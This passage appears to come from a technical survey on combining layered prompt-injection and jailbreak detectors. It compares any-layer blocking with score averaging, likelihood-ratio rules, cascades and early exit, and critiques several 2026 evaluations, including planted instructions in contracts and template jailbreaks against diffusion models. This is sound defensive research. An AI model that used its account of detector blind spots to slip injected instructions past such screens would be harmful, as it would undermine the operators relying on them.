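The diverse groups had fewer false positives than the Llama judges on three models' answers and more than twice as many on the other two. Their recall was also lower on those three and higher on the other two. They may therefore have flagged answers more or less readily than the Llama judges, without being better at separating harmful answers from harmless ones. Chen and colleagues would have needed to test three copies of each of the six models to isolate the effect of diversity, but they did so only for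 Llama.

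## Which rule catches more at the same false-positive rate

A fair comparison of the any-layer rule and the weighted average sets both to the same false-positive rate and then compares their recall. At arbitrary thresholds, the rule with the higher recall may just flag more prompts, harmful and harmless alike. The comparison of Chen and colleagues' groups of judges has the same flaw. Either rule can reach almost any recall if false blocks are ignored.

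*Passing the Test You Trained On* illustrates how much the false-positive rate matters when comparing single detectors. At its default threshold, the detector PIGuard caught about 73% of the injections in one agent benchmark but flagged 20% of the harmless texts. At a threshold that flagged only 1% of the harmless texts, it caught 2.1% of the injections. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 model caught 69.4% at the same false-positive rate.

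AUROC doesn't show which rule catches more at the same false-positive rate either. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* found that some detectors that ranked prompts reasonably well became almost useless when few false alarms were allowed.

The best combination can also depend on the false-positive rate. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested monitors for misaligned behaviour in language models. It combined a guard model with two measures of how unusual a text is, perplexity and Mahalanobis distance. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the guard model with perplexity had the highest recall (36.0%). At 1%, all three together had the highest (44.8%), and at 2%, the guard model with Mahalanobis distance did (56.3%).

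### Four layers with a 1% budget

To see what determines which rule catches more, suppose four layers each score prompts on an unbounded scale, such as logits. The operator rescales each layer's scores so that those for harmless prompts follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The layers' errors are independent, and the operator will accept false blocks on 1% of harmless prompts.

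The average of four independent scores has a standard deviation of 0.5. Only 1% of a bell curve lies more than 2.326 standard deviations above its mean, so the average needs a threshold of 2.326 × 0.5 = 1.163.

Under the any-layer rule, each layer can flag at most 0.251% of harmless prompts, based on the Šidák correction in the previous section. Each layer's threshold is therefore 2.806, the point above which 0.251% of a standard bell curve lies.

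Now suppose an attack raises one layer's score by 4 standard deviations and leaves the other three unchanged, much like prompt A.

- The average rises by 4/4 = 1. To reach 1.163 it needs another 0.163 from chance, which is 0.33 of its standard deviation. That happens 37% of the time.
- The affected layer's score now centres on 4, so it stays below 2.806 only if chance lowers it by more than 1.194. That happens 11.6% of the time. The other three layers add a few accidental catches, and the any-layer rule's recall is 88%.

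A second attack raises all four scores by 1.5, which is closer to prompt B.

- The average rises by 1.5. It falls short of 1.163 only if chance lowers it by more than 0.337, or 0.67 of its standard deviation, so it catches 75% of these attacks.
- Each layer needs another 1.306 from chance to reach its threshold, which happens 9.6% of the time. All four miss with probability 0.904⁴, or about 67%, so the any-layer rule catches 33%.

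The second attack also adds more in total across the layers, 6 standard deviations compared with 4 for the first. Keeping the total at 4 for both isolates the effect of how the attack is spread.

| Layers affected | Rise in each score | Recall, average | Recall, any-layer rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 37% | 88% |
| 2 | 2 | 37% | 38% |
| 3 | 1.33 | 37% | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 37% | 13% |

Averaging responds only to how much an attack raises the layers' risk scores in total, while the any-layer rule depends on how much of that increase falls on a single layer. In this example, the two rules catch the same share of attacks when the increase is split equally between two layers.

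The previous section's example of four stricter layers belongs at the bottom of such a table. In that example, attacks raise every layer's score by about 2.3 standard deviations. At a total false-positive rate of 1%, the any-layer rule would catch 78% of the attacks, and averaging the scores would catch 99%.

Real traffic contains both kinds of attack. If some attacks raise one score by 4 and the rest raise all four scores by 1.5, the any-layer rule catches more attacks overall than averaging when the first kind makes up more than about 45% of attacks.

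Averaging works better when the layers' scores are independent. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, stray high scores cancel out less often, so the average's threshold has to rise to 1.84. Its recall falls to 14% on the first attack and 33% on the second. The any-layer rule's thresholds can drop slightly, to 2.77, because more of its false blocks overlap. It catches 89% of the first attack and 26% of the second. Averaging still catches more of the second attack, but its lead shrinks from 42 percentage points to 7.

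### The best possible rule

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that a rule has the highest possible recall at any given false-positive rate if it calculates the likelihood ratio of all the layers' outputs for a prompt and blocks the prompt when the ratio is high enough.

Each possible set of four scores occurs in some share of attacks and some share of harmless prompts. The first share divided by the second is the set's likelihood ratio. To catch the most attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, the operator blocks the sets with the highest likelihood ratios first and continues in descending order until the blocked sets account for 1% of harmless prompts. Replacing any of these sets with one further down the list would catch fewer attacks for the same number of false blocks.

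If the layers are independent among harmless prompts and also among attacks, the logarithms of their likelihood ratios add:

log L = log L₁ + log L₂ + log L₃ + log L₄

For a layer whose score x follows a standard bell curve on harmless prompts and the same curve moved up by δ on attacks, the log ratio is

log Lᵢ = δxᵢ − δ²/2

When an attack raises every layer's score by the same amount, adding the layers' log ratios ranks prompts in the same order as adding their scores. Averaging is then the best possible rule, so no rule could catch more than 75% of the second attack at a 1% false-positive rate. When an attack always raises the score of one known layer, the other three layers have log ratios of 0. The best rule ignores them and allows that layer the full 1% false-positive rate, which catches 95% of the first attack.

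Usually the operator doesn't know which layer an attack will trigger. If each of the four is equally likely, the likelihood ratio is the average of four terms of the form exp(4xᵢ − 8). The largest score dominates that average, so the best rule is close to the any-layer rule. The log ratios no longer add, because the layers' scores aren't independent among attacks. When one layer's score is high, the others are probably at their ordinary level.

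Two sets of scores show how much the answer depends on the attacks the operator expects.

| Scores from the four layers | Likelihood ratio if attacks raise one unknown layer by 4 | Likelihood ratio if attacks raise all four by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0, 0 | 13.7 | 1 |
| 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 0.14 | 90 |

The any-layer rule would block only the first prompt, and averaging would block only the second. With a mixture of attacks, the correct likelihood ratio is a weighted average of the two columns, so neither simple rule is optimal in general.

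### Estimating the ratios

To use the best rule, an operator has to know how often attacks and harmless prompts produce each combination of scores. That takes labelled examples of both, and many more of them if the layers' scores depend on each other. With four layers and each layer's scores divided into ten bands, there are 10,000 combinations, most of which would never appear in a typical test set.

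Assuming independence makes the task much easier, because the operator can estimate each layer's ratio separately. *Ensembling LLMs for AI-Augmented Cybersecurity Software Requirements Generation* (2026) does this for language models that propose security requirements for software. It estimates how often each model's proposals include valid and invalid requirements, and uses those rates to weight the model's vote. The method adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total because a rate of zero would make a weight infinite.

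Rare events remain a problem even with that correction, because the estimated likelihood ratio depends heavily on the sample size. Suppose a layer flags 30 of 100 attacks and none of 200 harmless prompts. The corrected likelihood ratio of its alarm is (30.5/101)/(0.5/201), or about 121. If it had flagged none of 500 harmless prompts, the ratio would be about 303. Such rare alarms are especially important when few false positives are allowed.

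New attacks cause a deeper problem, because a likelihood ratio is estimated from the attacks in the sample. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained logistic regressions, which estimate log odds directly, on a language model's internal activations, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 collections. AUROC was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same collections, but 0.912 when Fomin left out each collection in turn and tested on it. With activations from other language models, AUROC fell by as much as 16.5 percentage points.

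One reason is that a classifier can learn to recognise which collection a prompt came from instead of whether it is an attack. Six of the collections contained only attacks and five contained only harmless prompts, so identifying the source was often enough to classify a prompt correctly. Another classifier identified a prompt's source collection with 96.6% accuracy.

Based on Biswas's measurements, a rule fitted to direct injections would give an alarm from the small Prompt-Guard-2 model a weight of log 16, or 2.8, when the correct weight on hijacks was log 1.2, or 0.2. An ordinary calibration check might not reveal this kind of error. For harmful instructions hidden in documents, one Prompt-Guard-2 model had a calibration error of 0.06 over all inputs, most of which were harmless, but 0.91 on the attacks alone.

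The any-layer rule and the average also have this problem, since both let through an attack that no layer recognises. But they have fewer settings to fit to old attacks, and an operator can set the any-layer thresholds and the threshold for an equally weighted average using only harmless prompts.

### Different rules on the same signals

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this directly in *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*. Diffusion language models write by filling in masked words over many steps. The researchers combined three signals from these models' internal calculations in four ways, aiming to flag no more than 10% of 450 harmless prompts. The attacks applied two template-based jailbreaks, PAD and DIJA, to 920 harmful requests.

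| Model and attack | Any signal | Highest signal | Sum | Learned combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B, PAD | 28.7% | 29.5% | 28.7% | 56.5% |
| LLaDA-8B, DIJA | 21.4% | 22.4% | 17.7% | 53.7% |
| LLaDA-1.5, DIJA | 9.8% | 12.3% | 12.8% | 29.8% |
| Dream-7B, PAD | 91.2% | 91.2% | 84.1% | 78.0% |

The first two methods are both versions of the any-layer rule. "Any signal" gives each signal a third of the permitted 10% false-positive rate and used only about 9% in total. "Highest signal" puts the signals on a common scale, sets one threshold for the largest and uses the full 10%, so it is the fairer comparison with the sum. It caught clearly more attacks than the sum in two of the four settings and nearly tied with it in the other two. Bach and colleagues had predicted this, because their theory implies that an attack must disturb at least one signal but not all three.

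The learned combination roughly doubled recall on the LLaDA models. Some signals gave these attacks lower scores than harmless prompts, and a learned rule can reverse such a signal, which neither a maximum nor a plain sum can do. But the learned combination did worst on Dream-7B, where one signal was strong by itself. It also learned from the same collection of attacks, so its gains may not extend to new ones.

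These results don't settle which rule catches more in prompt screening. The signals all come from inside one model while it writes an answer, a 10% false-positive rate is far too high for most services, and Bach and colleagues chose three of the four settings because the any-signal method was weakest there.

An experiment on intrusion detection shows more clearly how a budget can reverse the order. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large company's logs over ten periods of 36 hours. Rules and behavioural detectors produced warning signals, and each method combined those about a person, device or service into one risk score. Noisy-OR treats the signals as separate chances that something is wrong, so each new signal raises the score towards 1.

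| Method | Recall at default settings | False alarms per day | Recall within 10 false alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 61% | 399 | 2% |
| Noisy-OR | 62% | 290 | 10% |
| Highest signal | 16% | 0.9 | 16% |
| Noisy-OR with frequent signals discounted | 62% | 30 | 49% |

Within a budget of ten false alarms a day, the highest signal catches eight times as many attacks as the sum, although the sum seems almost four times as good at the default settings. The highest signal caught 16% of attacks with only 0.9 false alarms a day, so a lower threshold would probably catch more within the budget.

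Neither of them performed nearly as well as the last method, which gives a signal less weight the more often its rule fires. Because most activity in a company is harmless, that frequency roughly measures the signal's false-positive rate, one of the two rates used to calculate a likelihood ratio. Operators can measure it without any labelled attacks.

Canale also trained two combiners on labelled runs and tested them on seven others. With at most ten false alarms a day, a learned likelihood ratio that assumed independent signals caught 37% of attacks, and a more flexible learned model caught 59%. The discounted noisy-OR caught 45% on the same runs. It had higher average precision than the flexible model (0.86 against 0.77), but that measure doesn't fix a false-alarm limit.

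Canale tuned the detection rules on sixteen types of attack, then wrote ten new ones. Recall fell here too, from 85% on the old types to 22% on the new ones for the tuned rules, and from 90% to 22% for a method that combined their signals. The simulation also has unusually many attacks, about 35 a day in a company of 200 people.

### An input gate against selective review

Matching the false-positive rates can also make an apparent advantage disappear. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) compares two ways to protect a small language model using Jev, a model that returns a probability for a question the developer writes. One is a single input gate. The other is a tiered design that blocks prompts with high scores, allows those with low scores, and lets the language model answer the rest but has Jev check each of those answers before the user sees it.

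The test of both designs used 720 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that sound dangerous. At the original settings, the input gate let the model answer 2.4% of the harmful prompts and refused 10.8% of the harmless ones. The tiered design let it answer 5.6% and refused 4.0%. An operator worried about wrongful refusals might find reviewing answers worth the extra work.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari then raised the simple gate's threshold from 0.5 to 0.765, so that it refused 4.0% of the harmless prompts, as the tiered design did. The gate then answered 4.6% of the harmful prompts, fewer than the tiered design. After they tuned the tiered design too, it answered 3.9%, about five fewer prompts out of 720 than the simple gate. When both designs were allowed to refuse 10% of the harmless prompts, the tiered design answered two fewer harmful prompts than the gate.

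Even that small gain came from choosing thresholds on the test prompts. When they tuned on 60% of the prompts and tested on the rest, both designs answered 2.8% of the harmful prompts and refused 14.0% of the harmless ones. The tiered settings that performed best on the tuning prompts didn't include any review of answers. The refusal rate exceeded the 10% limit used for tuning, which isn't surprising because only about 150 harmless prompts determined the thresholds.

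At the original settings, the review stage blocked 13 answers. One of the researchers read them and found seven harmful and six safe. The test counts an answer as a failure whenever the model doesn't refuse a harmful prompt, although 6 of 40 such answers from the unprotected model were safe. A different way of judging answers could therefore change the small differences between the two designs.

### When "review" counts as a detection

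Many systems can also refer a doubtful prompt to a person, and the comparison then depends on how researchers count those referrals. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their own defence for this protocol, a standard for connecting language models to external tools. The defence can allow a text, block it or refer it for human review. They tested it on 3,479 malicious and 1,521 harmless texts and calculated the results in two ways.

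| | Pattern rules alone | Layers without a language-model reviewer | Layers with a language-model reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, counting reviews and blocks | 61.1% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| False-positive rate, counting reviews and blocks | 6.0% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| Recall, counting only blocks | 61.1% | 0.8% | 42.3% |
| False-positive rate, counting only blocks | 6.0% | 1.5% | 4.7% |
| Texts referred to a person | 0% | 68.5% | 38.6% |

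The layered system without a reviewer catches far more than the pattern rules if reviews count as detections, but almost nothing if only blocks count. Counting reviews as detections also gives the layered system identical results with and without the language-model reviewer, although the reviewer turned 1,492 referrals into blocks.

Attacks made up about 70% of the test texts, so ordinary traffic would produce fewer referrals. But the version without a reviewer still sent about 10% of harmless texts to a person. When testing added detectors, Munirathinam also counted a flag as a detection even if the scanner would not have blocked the prompt.

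The audit found other faults that could spoil a comparison of combining rules. The pattern rules tested alone differed from those inside the layered system. On the same texts, the first set flagged 2,216 and the second flagged 3,707, so the difference between the first two columns doesn't measure what the extra layers added. The system's blocking threshold also changed after a warm-up period. The system blocked some malicious texts near the start of the run but only referred them when they appeared again later.

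The test texts were also flawed, because about two-thirds of them placed another text inside one of five fixed templates, and four of those templates appeared only with attacks. A rule that checked only the template would have caught 72.8% of the attacks with no false positives, outperforming the pattern rules. Such a test could favour whichever combining rule gave more weight to a layer that recognised the templates.

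### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have compared the any-layer rule with the weighted average using the same set of separate screening layers and a false-positive rate low enough for real use. Cunningham and colleagues compared averages only with single detectors, and *Conf-Guard* reported how often each rule did better but not how much more the better rule caught.

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) compared several ways of combining models that check answers for errors. For every type of error, consulting weaker models only when the strongest was uncertain worked better than a vote. But the study scored the methods by balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of correct answers that pass. A system with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate has the same balanced accuracy as one with 81% recall and a 1% rate, though most operators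 would strongly prefer one to the other.

The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers would run every layer on every prompt, with early exit turned off, and store the raw scores. They could then apply each rule to the same scores without running any layer again, so only the combining rule would differ.

To compare the rules fairly, researchers who tune the average's weights should also tune how the any-layer rule divides its false-positive budget among the layers. They would set every threshold on one group of harmless prompts and measure the results on another, counting only actual blocks. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, they would need about 100,000 harmless prompts to keep the typical chance variation in the number of false blocks to about 10%.

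The attacks should come from several sources, with at least one kind left out of all tuning. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, a detector's rank on one benchmark barely predicted its rank on another. PIGuard ranked first on the BIPIA benchmark, with 95.1% recall at a 1% false-positive rate, but thirteenth of fifteen on another, where it caught 2.1% of attacks. Overall recall would mostly reflect the mix of attacks the researchers chose.

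A comparison of the two rules should report recall separately for each kind of attack, along with how many layers' scores that kind raises. The four-layer calculation predicts that the any-layer rule will catch more of the attacks that raise one layer's score a lot, and that the average will catch more of those that raise three or four layers' scores moderately. The stored scores would also show how common each kind is, which the calculation can't predict.

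## What stopping early saves and what it hides

When any layer can block a prompt, stopping early saves computation only on prompts that the system blocks. A layer that needs little computation can block a prompt before a more demanding layer runs, but a harmless prompt has to pass every layer before it reaches the model, because any remaining layer could still block it.

Suppose that in the example gateway the pattern rules cost 1 unit of computation per prompt, the similarity search 5, the trained classifier 20 and the language-model judge 500. A harmless prompt then costs 1 + 5 + 20 + 500 = 526 units. An attack that matches a pattern costs only 1. If each layer catches half of the attacks that reach it, the average cost of an attack is

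1 + 5/2 + 20/4 + 500/8 = 71

If 1% of prompts are attacks, screening takes an average of about 521 units of computation per prompt, so stopping attacks early saves less than 1%. If each layer also wrongly blocks 1% of harmless prompts, those mistakes save about three times as much computation as stopping attacks does. On a test set that is half attacks, stopping early would cut the average to about 299 units, a saving of 43%. Measuring computation on such a set therefore greatly overstates how much stopping early saves in ordinary traffic.

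It still makes sense to start with the layers that use the least compute, since the order doesn't change the verdict. If the judge ran first, screening the average attack would use 511 units instead of 71. The difference hardly matters unless there are many attacks.

Measured delays follow the same pattern. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026) describes a pipeline whose word filter takes less than a millisecond and intercepts most attacks. The remaining delay comes from prompts that pass the filter and reach slower checks, as students' ordinary questions normally do. On harmless queries, the three layers in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* took a median total of 61.2 milliseconds: 20.5 for the user's message, 11.5 for the retrieved documents and 29.2 for the answer.

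A weighted average can stop early on harmless prompts without changing any verdict. Prompt C, the student's security question, scores 0.30, 0.35 and 0.30 on the first three layers, a total of 0.95. Even if the judge gave it a 1, the average would be 1.95/4, or 0.4875, which is below the threshold of 0.5. The gateway can therefore let C through after 26 units of work. It can do the same for any prompt whose first three scores add up to less than 1. This works only because the judge cannot block a prompt by itself, which is also why low scores from the other layers can outweigh a high score from the judge.

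### Running the layers at the same time

An operator who cares more about delay than computation can run the layers in parallel. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) describes a system that directs requests to different models and starts its jailbreak and personal-data classifiers at the same time. The delay then depends mainly on the slowest check.

Running the layers in parallel saves more time when they take similar amounts of time. If the gateway's cost units were milliseconds, checking a harmless prompt would take 526 milliseconds in sequence and 500 in parallel. Four layers of 50 milliseconds each would take 200 in sequence and 50 in parallel. Some checks also have to wait for earlier steps to finish. The chatbot framework's third layer examines the model's answer, so it can't start until the model has written one.

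Running the layers in parallel loses most of the computation that early exit saves on attacks, because the judge has already started by the time the pattern rules find a match. But if the operator lets every layer finish, the log contains every layer's score for each prompt. With early exit, the operator can't tell from the log whether later layers would have caught the same attack, and makers of web firewalls also warn about this gap.

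### Sending only some prompts to the judge

Large savings require letting harmless prompts skip the judge. If the three light layers examine everything and send only 5% of prompts on, the average cost is

1 + 5 + 20 + 0.05 × 500 = 51

That is about a tenth of 526. In Kramár and colleagues' two-threshold design, the operator sets this overhead by moving the thresholds, which changes the share of prompts that fall between them.

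This is no longer the any-layer rule, because the judge can't block the other 95% of prompts. The effect on detection depends on which attacks reach the judge. Suppose again that each layer catches half of all attacks and that their errors are independent. The three light layers catch 87.5%, and a judge that checked every prompt would add 6.25 percentage points. If the attacks that the light layers miss look no more doubtful than harmless prompts, only 5% of those attacks reach the judge, and it adds 0.3 points. If 80% of the missed attacks look doubtful, the judge adds 5 points.

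The judge also makes fewer false blocks when it receives fewer prompts. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it would add about 9,700 false blocks per million harmless prompts if it examined everything the other layers let through, but about 500 if it examined 5% of them. In practice the number would probably be higher than 500, because doubtful prompts are harder to judge.

To find out which attacks the light layers miss, an operator could also send the judge a random 1% of the prompts those layers clear. This raises the average cost only from 51 to about 56 units. But if a million prompts include 1,000 attacks, the light layers miss 125 of them, and the sample would contain about one of those, so the operator would need to collect results over many millions of prompts.

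### When the first stage is the expensive one

Every prompt goes through the first stage, so the average computation per prompt can't fall below what that stage uses. In the two-stage cascade of Cunningham and colleagues, the light classifier uses about a third as much computation as the stronger one, which examines roughly 10% of traffic. The light classifier therefore accounts for about 77% of the total, and sending fewer prompts to the second stage would save little. Replacing the light classifier with a probe that needs almost no extra computation saved much more than the drop in the escalation rate to 5.5%.

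The later stage can instead account for most of the compute if each check there uses enough. *Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026) describes a fast model that screens web requests and may send up to 5% of harmless ones to a slower examination. At that rate, the slow stage uses more compute in total than the fast one if each examination uses more than 20 times as much as a fast check. An unexpected rise in escalations also increases compute. If the share of prompts reaching the example gateway's judge rose from 5% to 50%, the average compute per prompt would rise from 51 to 276 units.

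A "light" stage isn't always faster, either. Chen (2026), in *COGNIT-Guard*, screened prompts with a word-statistics classifier on an ordinary processor and sent those with low confidence to a stronger model on an AI accelerator. In a live test, only 7 of 130 prompts went to the stronger model, yet the cascade averaged 41.6 milliseconds per prompt, compared with 21.8 for the stronger model alone. Most of the delay came from the first stage, which took 38.9 milliseconds because it split the text into words and compared it with stored examples. Chen also timed the classifier's final step by itself, at 10.5 milliseconds, but that figure leaves out most of the first stage's time. The cascade does leave the accelerator free for other work about 95% of the time it would otherwise have been needed.

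### Confident mistakes in GuardChain

GuardChain, Majhi and colleagues' three-stage system, sends only doubtful prompts, those scoring between 0.35 and 0.65, on to the next stage. Its pattern rules and word-frequency classifier run on an ordinary processor, and its small neural network runs on a graphics processor.

Majhi and colleagues tested the system on prompts from the same sources as the training data and on prompts from five other sources. The second test had 3,196 attacks but only 100 harmless prompts, so a system that blocked everything would have had an F1 score of 0.985. Recall and false blocks are more informative for that test.

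| | F1, familiar sources | Delay, familiar sources | Recall, new sources | Harmless prompts blocked, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency classifier alone | 0.968 | 49.4 ms | 26.0% | 3 of 100 |
| Neural network alone | 0.960 | 24.3 ms | 97.5% | 42 of 100 |
| GuardChain | 0.911 | 32.8 ms | 40.2% | 7 of 100 |

Only 1.9% of prompts from familiar sources reached the neural network, but GuardChain was still slower than the network alone and less accurate than either model. The pattern rules probably explain the lower accuracy. They decided about 18% of the prompts, and adding them to the word-frequency classifier, without the neural network, lowered F1 from 0.968 to 0.909. Those prompts never reached either model, so neither could correct the rules' decisions. GuardChain did better on a third test, which used disguised prompts. Its F1 was 0.942, close to the classifier's 0.948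 and above the network's 0.927.

The new sources exposed a more serious problem. The word-frequency classifier gives almost no weight to words that weren't in its training data, so it scored many new attacks as clearly harmless rather than doubtful. Adding the neural network reduced the number of missed attacks from 2,307 to 1,910. The network missed only about 80 when it examined every prompt, so nearly all of those 1,910 must have passed an earlier stage without reaching it.

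That comparison overstates the network's performance, because it caught 97.5% of attacks while blocking 42 of the 100 harmless prompts. With a higher threshold for blocking, it would have caught fewer attacks. Adjusting that threshold can't help with attacks that never reach the network. To send more of them there, the operator has to widen the range of scores that the earlier stage treats as doubtful. When Majhi and colleagues widened it from 0.05 to 0.15 either side of the midpoint, F1 on the new sources rose from 0.478 to 0.573, and the average delay rose from 39.4 to 42.9 milliseconds.

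GuardChain mainly saves money, because ordinary processors are cheaper to rent than graphics processors. Majhi and colleagues estimate that a million requests cost $6.80 with the neural network alone and $3.58 with GuardChain on the new sources, where 20.3% of prompts reached the network. Their estimate seems to include only the cost of the stage that decided each prompt. Counting both models for those 20.3% raises GuardChain's cost to about $4.15, which is still much less than $6.80.

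Classifiers that don't rely on word counts can also make confident mistakes on unfamiliar attacks. Kisielewicz and colleagues trained web-attack detectors with one family of attack left out, then tested them on that family. For one family, the language-model classifier ModernBERT gave 37% to 60% of the attacks a probability below 0.05 of being an attack, depending on the training run. It sent on only 50% to 81% of that family, but nearly all of the same requests when its training had included that kind of attack. Two commercial models, used without any training on the task, sent on at least 97.6% of every family. Their developers haven't disclosed their training data, which may have included these attacks.

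A score that ranks attacks well can still miss many of them once a threshold is set. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*, found that low confidence distinguished hijacked answers from normal ones with an AUROC of at least 0.92. Yet an alarm with a target false-alarm rate of 5% missed 36% to 73% of the hijacks from a simple injected note.

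### Checking alarms instead of doubts

A confirming cascade sends alarms to the stronger layer, however confident the first layer is. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (Heimann, Taylor and Jacob, November 2026) compared this approach with a stricter threshold in software that uses a language model to review contracts. The other party to the deal could plant instructions in the text.

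Claude Haiku 4.5, a mid-sized language model, first checked every contract in short sections. One version of the system accepted only the alarms that Haiku reported with at least 95% confidence. The other sent every alarm to the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 to check. Heimann and colleagues also tested some contracts to which they had added a harmless instruction for any AI reviewer to include the agreement's effective date in its summary.

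| | 95% confidence threshold | Alarms checked by stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Planted attacks detected | 84.4% | 90.0% |
| Ordinary contracts flagged | 0.53% | 0.00% |
| Contracts with the harmless instruction flagged | 65.0% | 0.0% |

A second opinion from the stronger model did better than the confidence threshold on all three measures. The difference was at most a few documents on ordinary contracts, but it was large on contracts containing the harmless instruction. Haiku alone flagged 80% of these, and its confidence in most of them was so high that the threshold removed few of the mistakes. The threshold also discarded some correct alarms, whereas the stronger model removed the false ones without lowering recall.

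Checking the alarms added only about 0.02 cents per contract to the cost of using Haiku alone. The whole cascade cost 6.5 times less than having Opus read everything, because few sections raised an alarm. Heimann and colleagues didn't measure delay, which might matter more than cost to a lawyer waiting for an answer.

The cascade still can't catch an attack that Haiku fails to flag, so the designer has good reason to set the first model's threshold low. A system that escalates only doubtful cases is less able to do this if its first layer scores new attacks near zero.

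### How much a layer can change

When earlier layers choose which prompts a later layer examines, the later layer's accuracy may have little effect on the system. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş demonstrated this in October 2026 with BARBICAN, their gateway for requests to external tools. BARBICAN is the system in which switching off one stage changed from 12 to 674 decisions, depending on what "off" meant.

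BARBICAN starts with pattern rules and a layer that measures how similar a prompt is to known categories of attack. Two thresholds then separate prompts to block, prompts to allow and borderline prompts. The borderline ones go to an arbitrator, a small neural classifier. The gateway is fail-closed, so it blocks any prompt whose status remains unresolved. It releases a borderline prompt only if the arbitrator classifies it as harmless and the prompt also satisfies other release rules.

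Half of the 25,000 test prompts were attacks. The arbitrator received 7,453 prompts, about 97% of them attacks, because the earlier layers had already let most harmless prompts through. It classified 1,342 as harmless, but the gateway still blocked 1,330 of these and released the other 12, all of which were attacks.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş then replaced the arbitrator's verdict with a constant and left everything else running. When the verdict was always "attack", the gateway blocked the 12 prompts it had previously released. When it was always "harmless", the gateway released 152 prompts. No other outcome depended on the verdict, so the arbitrator could change at most 152 of the 25,000 decisions, or 0.6%. All 152 prompts were attacks, so no classifier in that position could have made more correct decisions than one that always answered "attack".

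| Change | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Arbitrator off, borderline prompts treated as attacks | 12 |
| Arbitrator off, borderline prompts left unresolved | 135 |
| Arbitrator off, borderline prompts treated as allowed | 674 |
| Verdict always "attack" | 12 |
| Verdict always "harmless" | 140 |
| Stronger classifier as arbitrator | 16 |
| Same stronger classifier in the similarity layer | 1,015 |

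The table compares each version with the original gateway, which already released 12 of the 152 prompts, so the always-"harmless" version changed 140 decisions.

The 674 changed outcomes mainly reflect the loss of the fail-closed rule, which no longer applied to the borderline prompts once the test treated them as allowed. A later check blocked 6,767 of these prompts again, and 686 got through, including the 12 that the original gateway had released. Because nearly all of the 674 changes were attacks getting through, someone could mistake the figure for the arbitrator's contribution and spend months improving a classifier whose verdicts rarely affect the gateway's decisions.

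Improving the arbitrator made the gateway's results slightly worse. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found that a wrong setting had been garbling the arbitrator's input. Correcting it raised the arbitrator's AUROC from 0.392, worse than guessing, to 0.855. But the gateway's recall fell from 80.67% to 80.34%, and its false-positive rate stayed the same. The corrected arbitrator answered "harmless" more often, and the only prompts that the release rules let through were attacks.

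When the larger Prompt-Guard-2 model replaced the arbitrator, it correctly classified 202 borderline prompts as harmless, but the gateway released none of them. The same model had far more effect in the similarity layer, where its scores helped determine which prompts reached the arbitrator. There it raised recall to 81.31% and lowered the false-positive rate from 4.16% to 3.69%.

BARBICAN is one unusual system, and its developers' software generated more than four fifths of the test prompts. On a separate set of prompts, only 44% of the borderline cases were attacks, so an accurate arbitrator should have had many harmless prompts to release. The replacement classifier correctly cleared 114 of them, but the gateway's release rules alone were enough to keep all 114 blocked.

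A later layer can be useful in a different arrangement, where it arbitrates borderline prompts. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş simulated such a cascade with public classifiers. About 48% of the 3,541 borderline prompts were attacks, and the arbitrator could release 1,231 harmless ones. With Llama Guard 3 as arbitrator, the cascade made 519 more correct decisions than it would have by giving every borderline prompt the same verdict, whichever verdict worked better. When they moved the thresholds so that at least 97% of the borderline prompts were attacks, even a perfect arbitrator could have improved no more than 80 decisions in 3,000.

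SafeHarness, a defence for AI agents, also has a layer that can't affect whether an input is flagged. The system consults a language model only when a pattern matches, then flags the input if either the pattern or the model raises an alarm. The match is enough to flag the input whatever the model concludes, although the model does rewrite the text that the agent receives. Letting any layer flag an input and seeking a second opinion only on alarms are each reasonable designs, but when they are combined, the second opinion can't overturn a false alarm.

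The effect of deleting a layer from a weighted average depends on what happens to the other weights. Prompt B scores 0.60 on all four layers. If the operator removes the judge and rescales the other weights to sum to 1, the average stays at 0.60 and the gateway blocks B. If the operator leaves the other weights at 0.25 each, the average falls to 0.45 and B gets through. Setting the judge's score to 0 and then to 1 avoids this choice and shows which prompts its score can affect.

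Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş recommend running both constant verdicts alongside any test that removes a layer. They also want developers to report what share of the prompts reaching the layer are attacks, how many harmless prompts its verdict can release, and what happens to its prompts when it is off. No developer of the 19 layered defences they examined reported the share of attacks or tried a constant verdict. Under the any-layer rule, a constant "safe" verdict is enough to show which blocks depend on a layer. However, the operator must run the later layers on every prompt that layer blocked, which early exit normally prevents.

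## Rules that keep a veto and still add up weak evidence

Website firewalls faced the same choice before language models did. The OWASP Core Rule Set is a free collection of rules for detecting attacks in web requests, and firewall software such as ModSecurity applies them before a request reaches the site. In its older mode, the first matching rule blocks the request and ends the checks, as the Core Rule Set's *Self-Contained Mode* page explains. Since version 3.0, the default has been to run every rule, add up points for the matches and block the request if the total reaches a threshold. The maintainers now discourage the older mode, partly because several minor alerts may together justify a block when none does alone.

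### Points that accumulate

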